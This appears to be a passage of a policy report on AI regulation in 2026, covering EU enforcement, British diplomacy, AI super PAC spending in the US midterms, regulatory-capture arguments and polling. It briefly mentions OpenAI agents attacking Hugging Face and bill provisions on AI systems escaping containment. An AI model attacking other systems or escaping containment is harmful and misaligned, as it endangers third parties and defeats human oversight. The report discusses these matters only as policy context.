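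In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", although its high-risk duties would not apply for another 15 months. A draft procedure from October would let the AI Office restart the five-year time limit on fines at each of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by dragging out an investigation.

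By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine against any model developer. Four months is too short to prove that the Commission is timid, since it took about 13 months to issue the first fines under its digital competition law, against Apple and Meta.

### Britain waits for other countries

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, has no dedicated AI law. It relies on existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to deal with AI in their fields. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill.

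Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On November 30 he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

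An international agreement would answer the objection that strict rules in one country just move the work to another. But the G20 includes China and the United States, whose president wants as little regulation as possible, and a statement of principles would not bind any company. Burnham's party has a majority in the House of Commons, so Britain could legislate while it negotiates, but ministers have chosen to wait.

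## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate in November 2026. The new Congress will decide whether federal law overrides state AI laws, so both sides of that debate had a reason to spend, and they had been building super PACs for more than a year. Most of the candidates that the anti-regulation side backed in close races lost, but those losses are weaker evidence about the influence of its money than they appear.

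### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, Koltai (2026) puts its funding at $125 million. The money came from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, and from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. OpenAI itself is not listed as a donor. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big, a super PAC that advertises to Democrats, and American Mission, which advertises to Republicans.

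Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger rules and also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, funds both arms and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that Anthropic gave millions of that on the condition that nobody spend it on elections.

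Two smaller groups focused on attacking candidates. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, runs Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls the two groups "AI Populists" because they object less to the technology than to who controls it. Guardrails says it wants "to make AI money politically toxic".

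### What they copied from crypto

The model for this spending was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Crypto groups spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, including $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who wanted strict rules for crypto, lost his seat. Fairshake immediately took credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

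Brown might well have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points that year. But the method can work even if the money didn't decide the race. A group raises a very large fund, spends heavily against one or two prominent opponents, and gives smaller sums to friendly candidates in both parties. Other politicians then have to wonder whether they will be targeted next.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors are following this model closely and had given more than $180 million by September. The center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, says that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". But its total includes gifts from Anthropic, which wanted different policies from the ones Andreessen and Brockman wanted. In 2024, no comparable fund opposed Fairshake.

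### Why so few advertisements mentioned AI

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI networks and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both. Public First's two arms also took opposite positions on Trump in their Texas advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat.

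One reason Leading the Future's advertisements don't explain its cause is that the cause is unpopular, so explaining it would probably lose the candidate votes. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group friendly to the industry, did run an advertisement promoting AI in support of Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, and he lost a seat that Republicans had held for generations.

Both networks probably kept quiet about AI in their advertisements because the advertisements were meant to win votes, and most voters choose on other subjects. Unpopularity can't explain Public First's silence, since polls favour its position. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The crypto groups had reached the same conclusion earlier, and their advertisements in important races "avoided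 mentioning crypto altogether" (Fortune, 2024). Politicians and their advisers know who paid, so the donors' message reaches them anyway. The voters who see the advertisements mostly don't know, so they can hardly hold a candidate to account for being indebted to the donors.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary wins the seat. Alex Bores, a member of the state Assembly and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 primary. Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target.

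Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's total for the two networks is lower, at $21.3 million. Rogelberg's is higher, at $27 million, because it includes other groups that supported Bores. On any of these counts, AI money for Bores comfortably exceeded AI money against him.

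Bores came second. Micah Lasher, also a member of the Assembly, won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had backed him with $10 million. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not "be taking my cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment. He also promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores.

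Leading the Future could claim the defeat of Bores, who led the push for a state AI law, but it said strangely little about it. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would go on backing candidates who favour a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, read that as an admission. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that a backlash against the attacks had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes" of Congress. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

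Calvin's reading doesn't explain why Bores lost. If the attacks helped him, the $15 million or more that his allies spent presumably did too. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought that neither side got what it paid for. Public First had wanted to be able to say that it elected a champion of AI regulation, and Leading the Future had replaced one supporter of regulation with another. The $8.1 million seems not to have changed how the 12th district's representative will vote on AI in Congress.

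### The general election

Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on federal races up to November 6, with $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side of its opponents, including Public First. In that count, groups that wanted more regulation outspent those that wanted less, contrary to how people usually describe AI money. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, had already counted $79 million across 68 seats by November 3, so the total depends on which groups are included. It may also change with the groups' post-election reports, due on December 3.

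Leading the Future entered three competitive races, and its candidates lost all of them:

- Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, had $4.8 million of support from the network. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".
- Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, had about $590,000.
- Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, had $509,000.

That list is a little unfair to the network. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records the money for Buckhout as primary spending, and she won her primary. Leading the Future also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who beat a Republican supported by Public First. The network's other wins came in safe seats.

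The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Brian Poindexter in Ohio. So did Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, who takes over Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Of the Republicans Public First backed, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, as did Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida.

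Judged only by election results, the two attack groups had the best record. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican whom Brown beat in Ohio, so they targeted ten different people in total.

Each side claimed to be pleased, or at least undeterred. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future, which had a little over $20 million left, said 2028 would show "who actually cares". In October, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

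### Late caution and Delaware companies

By late October, the two main networks had spent very little on the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge compared federal filings with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million.

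White, by contrast, found that 72% of tech money went to competitive races. The two figures are compatible because hers combines AI spending with crypto spending, which reached $64 million in Ohio alone, and counts close primaries, such as the one in Manhattan, as competitive.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI. That may be part of the explanation, but primaries are also a sensible place to spend, and a group that cared only about results might have chosen much the same races. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in a general election, when most voters choose their party. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

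It is harder to see what else the money bought. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, which reported that Leading the Future's two arms routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. Each payment covered a mix of advertising, production and consulting. Super PACs have to report whom they pay, but routing payments through another company can hide the pollsters and advertising firms that did the work.

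The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in May that this breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The FEC can't settle the matter at present because it has too few members to act on complaints.

### Why the results are poor evidence

A super PAC can improve its win rate by backing likely winners. Fairshake told a newsletter in November that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its $154.5 million had gone to losing causes. Brown returned to the Senate despite the $64 million crypto groups had spent to stop him.

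A poor record can also mislead, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and almost anyone who backed Republicans in close races did badly. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) tracks how much of each group's money went to winners. The first four groups in the table are the parties' big super PACs, which had no special interest in AI, and the fifth is Fairshake's Republican arm.

| Group | Side | Spent in decided general-election races | Share that backed the winner |
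|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Republican | $345.1m | 3% |
| CLF | Republican | $221.5m | 4% |
| HMP | Democratic | $275.8m | 91% |
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5m | 100% |
| Defend American Jobs | Republican (crypto) | $72.5m | 22% |

Only 3% of the spending by the Republicans' main Senate fund backed winners, so we can't learn much about AI from Darline Graham's defeat. We can't learn much from the attack groups' perfect record either, since nearly all their targets were Republicans. The national swing against Republicans can't explain the loss of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails opposed, but one race is very little evidence.

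Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI "booster", and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were boosters. This is evidence that being a booster hurt Republicans only if boosters made up a smaller share of those who kept their seats.

The side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 two-candidate races that PaidForPolitics had results for. This is weak evidence that money wins elections, because donors prefer likely winners, so popular candidates would attract more money even if it had no effect. The economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem in 1994 by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once with different levels of spending. He found that extra spending moved very few votes. Researchers can't make a similar comparison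 for Bores and Lasher, because their race can't be rerun without the super PACs.

### Does the threat work?

Winning seats may not be the main purpose. Kovacevich told Fortune that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's signal is that anyone who pushes AI regulation without consulting the industry will become a target. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

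A threat of this kind leaves almost no trace if it works. Suppose a group has $10 million and tells 50 legislators that it will spend all of it against the first one to sponsor a strict AI bill. If they believe it, nobody sponsors the bill, and the group has influenced all 50 without spending anything on an election. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan called this the iceberg theory of campaign contributions in 2013, and offered it as an answer to Tullock's puzzle about why there is so little money in politics. They argued that visible donations are small because groups get most of their influence by threatening to spend.

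Crypto is the best case for the theory. In June 2025, seven months after Brown's defeat, 18 Senate Democrats voted for the Genius Act, a law on dollar-backed digital coins that the industry badly wanted. Their votes fit three explanations. Some may have been afraid of Fairshake. Others, such as Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, had reason to be grateful to it, because it had spent about $10 million helping each of them. Others probably thought it was a decent bill.

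The evidence on AI is mixed, but on the whole it suggests that the money did not have a strong effect. New York, Illinois and California all enacted AI laws after Leading the Future appeared. Lasher had just watched the network spend $8.1 million against a rival, yet he promised to do what that rival would have done. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and won his race for the state Senate. But Governor Kathy Hochul scaled back the RAISE Act the month after the network named Bores as a target, though she had several other reasons to do so. The laws that passed also don't show whether the spending deterred legislators from writing other bills.

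The threat is also weaker than crypto's was, because a lawmaker whom Leading the Future attacks may now get more money from Public First than the attack cost. But this protection depends largely on one company, Anthropic, so a legislator whose bill Anthropic also disliked could not count on it.

White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they have much less reason to be afraid after November. Researchers could test whether AI money ever inspired the same fear. State legislators who hope to run for Congress have more to lose from a super PAC than colleagues about to retire. If the threat worked, ambitious legislators should have sponsored fewer strict AI bills than retiring ones after Leading the Future started, and the gap should have been smaller before. Early drafts of bills and interviews with staff would help show whether anyone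 mentioned the money. Wei and colleagues held their interviews before any of these groups existed, so the same questions are worth asking again.

The new Congress offers another test of whether fear of the super PACs held members back. It will probably produce more AI bills simply because it has more Democrats, so the comparison should be limited to returning members. If those in competitive seats start to sponsor rules they used to avoid, and those in safe seats change less, that fear was probably part of the reason.

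## Do companies that ask for safety rules write them for their own benefit?

Much of the money supporting stricter AI rules in the 2026 elections came from Anthropic, which would have to follow them. When a company campaigns for rules on itself, people may suspect that it expects to gain from them. Some critics think Anthropic wants rules so demanding that smaller rivals can't comply. Others think the large developers want weak rules to prevent stricter ones.

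### How a rule can help the firm it binds

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer, whatever its size, $20 million a year in audits, lawyers and safety staff. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million, which would probably close. If all the start-up's customers moved to the large company, and 60% of what they paid was profit, the large company would gain $24 million a year, more than the $20 million it spends to comply.

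If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up keeps its customers and the large company pays $20 million. The threshold helps medium-sized rivals less, since a company just above it would spend 4% of its revenue. If the law also requires developers to be able to shut their models down, the threshold can't help a large developer that lets anyone download its models, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers.

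A rule that benefits the companies it binds may also benefit the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it to a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both can make the technology safer and leave both companies better off than with no regulation, because the standards commit each company to do its share. Weak standards for the adapting company alone can make the technology less safe, which counts against IBM's proposal to regulate only uses. These results come from a model and are not evidence about real companies.

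### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. Politicians could please both groups while citing the Baptists' respectable argument.

Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. His bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect a small cartel of approved developers from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms after 2008, which left the biggest banks bigger. But small American banks had been disappearing since the 1980s. Andreessen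 also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in the start-ups he wants to protect.

Yandle's theory is also compatible with the Baptists being right. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, publicly supported international limits in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling the substitutes. The limits still worked. The theory is more useful as a reason to read the details of a bill, where a company's interest is likely to show.

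### The accusations against Anthropic and its allies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI.

The accusation fits poorly with the laws themselves. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue over $500 million. Amodei made this point in reply, and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. When Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 in 2024, it had about 500 employees, so a fixed cost would have been a greater burden for Anthropic than for Google. Even Dean Ball, a policy researcher who is wary of AI regulators, writes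 that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades.

Warnings of catastrophe also come from people who don't profit from AI sales, such as Yoshua Bengio, a university professor. In October 2026 he told the AI news site Transformer that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies, advice that would make it harder for Anthropic to recruit them.

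Anthropic's defenders say that it has also accepted real disadvantages. Amodei believes that parts of the government have been hostile to the company partly because it fights for regulation. This is plausible but hard to prove, and some of the rules Anthropic wants would cost it little, because a company that has already hired safety staff loses little when the law makes its rivals hire them too. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei has asked the government to impose his proposals on every frontier developer, and that Anthropic already follows some of them voluntarily.

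Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make nearly the opposite accusation in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), arguing that companies use technical safety work to hold off binding oversight. For example, a company may present encryption or synthetic data as protection for users while using it to move its data practices outside the reach of privacy law. A company that designs its own safety tests can also tell legislators that it already has the problem under control. This does happen, but published safety work can also help legislators, because a developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities can't easily claim that nobody knows how to do so. SB 53 made such voluntary practices mandatory.

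### Donors who fear catastrophe

Some critics focus on philanthropists rather than companies. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has also financed many of the think tanks and researchers who work on catastrophic risk. Critics said the advisers would steer Congress towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

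Horizon replied that it does not tell its fellows what to think, and the offices choose whom to take. Congress also pays too little to hire many AI experts itself. Still, a foundation that pays for experts who share its concerns can set the agenda without telling any of them what to write, just as a technology company can. Donors who fear catastrophe mostly don't stand to profit from the rules, so their conflict of interest is weaker than Meta's. But voters didn't choose these donors either, and an office that borrows an adviser should disclose who pays that adviser.

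### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text never mentions Anthropic. The bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator of frontier models and require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days.

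The main bill already before Congress was Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Both texts would let the government seek to stop a model that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of disaster. Both would override state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) together show that the two texts give the regulator very different powers.

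| Provision | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Size tests | $500m in revenue | Safety plans and yearly audits: over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn spent on AI in three years. Continuing outside assessment: over $5bn and at least $10bn |
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves | Need a federal licence |
| Who can halt a model | A federal court, for 45 days at first | The commerce secretary, for 45 days at first |
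| Power to set safety standards | None | Minimum standards for safety plans and assessments |

Safety advocates objected most to the rules on evaluators and on halting a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licences, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". To halt a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that did not have to defer to its judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the campaigner Nathan Calvin said the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

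The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that it would arguably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. However, he considers its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had recent reason to fear an unchecked regulator, because the Commerce Department's export controls had taken its models offline in June. Even so, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said its draft bill would leave export controls in place. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino comparing the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replies that an AI disaster may be irreversible, so officials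 should halt the model first and argue afterwards.

Amodei has defended court review by arguing that an agency free to block any model may become lax because nobody makes it explain its decisions, whereas one that must justify them in court becomes more rigorous. American safety law offers a rough test. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out of immediate danger on their own authority, while inspectors of most other workplaces have to ask a court to stop the work. Mine inspectors use their power far more often than the other inspectors go to court. Court review may make decisions more careful, as Amodei argues, but an agency that seldom acts would be little use in an emergency.

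The draft doesn't look much like an attempt to shut out rivals. Its lower computing threshold would have covered more developers, but its revenue test would have spared small ones the heaviest duties. It would mainly have benefited large developers, including Anthropic's competitors, by limiting what any government could do to them. That fits the suspicion that companies want weak national rules better than it fits Sacks's accusation.

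### What Anthropic said it would change

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, within days of the leak, Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which came from California law. He defended the general approach to court orders but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

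In early December Amodei published a longer defence, which appears in translation in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted that the draft overrode too much state law and that he had not read it. He described it as a hurried attempt to turn part of Anthropic's published policy into legal language, not a complete bill. Anthropic would now support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. It would want federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed.

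This account may well be true, but the haste is not very reassuring, because a congressional office with few AI experts might have copied the text into a real bill. Anthropic also announced the corrections only after Politico had shown the draft to people outside the few offices that received it. Waiting periods would be a more convincing sign of good faith than another transparency law, because they would slow Anthropic's research.

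### OpenAI's changing positions

OpenAI has changed its position more. In 2022 it lobbied in Brussels against the "high-risk" label. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said Congress should make the rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which is close to the bargain that Yew and Judge describe. Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

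In 2026 OpenAI supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters. Later that year, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It also disagreed with Anthropic about a Massachusetts bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

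OpenAI was most supportive of strict rules when Congress was unlikely to pass any, and again after an accident had made them likely. If it had wanted a licensing requirement to keep out competitors, it would have kept asking for one. Its position seems to have changed with the politics, so legislators shouldn't count on its support lasting until the vote.

### Would private regulators be harder to capture?

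Some people who fear capture conclude that the government should not do most of the regulating. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

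Ball argues that a central regulator would depend on the companies' expertise and come to defer to them. He worries even more about pressure from other industries. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions. For example, they might demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also expects governments to pay their AI regulators too little and to adopt new technology slowly, while competing private bodies could try different methods.

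Jack Clark helped to develop the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* before he co-founded Anthropic. Clark (2020) complained that self-regulation left most of the power "in the hands of commercial entities with a conflict of interest". But private regulators have a similar conflict if the developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top grades to many bad ones.

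Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories polluted less. The auditors were private in both groups, so the difference came from who chose, paid and checked them.

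Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and government would still authorise and supervise the private bodies. But the supervisor would need the skill and independence that he doubts a central regulator would have, so an industry could capture the supervisor instead. He is right about the money, and private evaluators could supply expertise that a small agency lacks. But they would be harder to capture only if a strong public authority licensed them.

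The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes some way towards this. It requires evaluators to prove they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But developers would still pick their own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories did. California's November recommendations, under which the state might assign auditors to companies, are closer to the arrangement that worked.

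### What legislators gain when companies disagree

Amodei says that SB 1047 had almost no chance of becoming law unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, and that Anthropic did not yet count as large. He says SB 53's author later had to compromise until a large company other than Anthropic was at least neutral. If he is right, disagreement among companies helps legislators pass rules, but only rules that the second most willing company will not oppose. Amodei has a reason to give this account, since it excuses the compromises he supported, but it is consistent with the veto of SB 1047 and the weaker law that followed.

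Disagreement between AI companies gives legislators better information. When OpenAI and Google call frequent outside evaluations impractical, a legislator can ask Anthropic, which runs the same kind of business, whether that is true. Legislators get much less help on subjects where the companies share an interest. Authors have sued both OpenAI and Anthropic for training models on their books, so a senator who wants a strong copyright law will have to get advice elsewhere.

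Legislators can also write proposals that no company has offered. Less than three weeks after Trahan published her plan to let stricter state laws survive, Amodei said Anthropic wanted federal law to work mainly that way too.

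## Does public opinion about AI reach the law?

Sixty-five percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, say the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Congress still has not passed a broad AI law. Lobbying may be one reason, but few voters rank AI among their top concerns. Political scientists also disagree about how closely American policy follows public opinion on any subject.

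### What Americans say

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% too slow, and roughly a quarter about right. The share who thought it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

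About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, the reason Trump gives for opposing a slowdown.

Any single poll can mislead, so Roser (2026) compared five in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He included only surveys with random samples, because anyone can join the panels behind many online polls. One such opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 considered the Holocaust a myth, while Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. The table adds Gallup's figure for negative views, taken from Semafor, and the Annenberg center's own results.

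| Survey (2026) | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |
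| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

The share of positive answers is highest in Quinnipiac's poll, where nearly everyone chose one side or the other. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which 37% of Pew's respondents chose. Negative answers therefore outnumber positive ones in all three polls, but the margin depends heavily on the wording.

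Strong feelings about AI are mostly hostile, as the Ipsos figures show. In another Quinnipiac poll, in September, 38% of Americans said they were very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is a generous reading, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a threat they think very unlikely. The 38% is the safer figure, and still a large share of Americans.

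Most of the change in Pew Research Center's results came in a single year. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even though AI has improved enormously. Gallup, however, found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026.

### Other countries

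Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America tend to be excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans tend to be nervous. Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence" made them excited and, separately, nervous. The regional averages come from Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

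| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

North Americans are the most nervous about AI. Europeans are slightly less nervous than people in the Asia-Pacific countries, and differ mainly in being less excited. Ipsos probably overstates the enthusiasm in some countries, because its samples in China, India, Indonesia and a dozen others are richer, more urban or better educated than the general population.

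Poll results abroad also depend on what the question is about. In September 2026, Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). A Pew survey of 37 countries, published the same month, found that more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

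### Can people imagine refusing AI?

Americans are among the people least excited about AI in Ipsos's polling, although Postman's theory implies that they should find it especially hard to question, since he thought the United States was the only country that had become a technopoly. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed its development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

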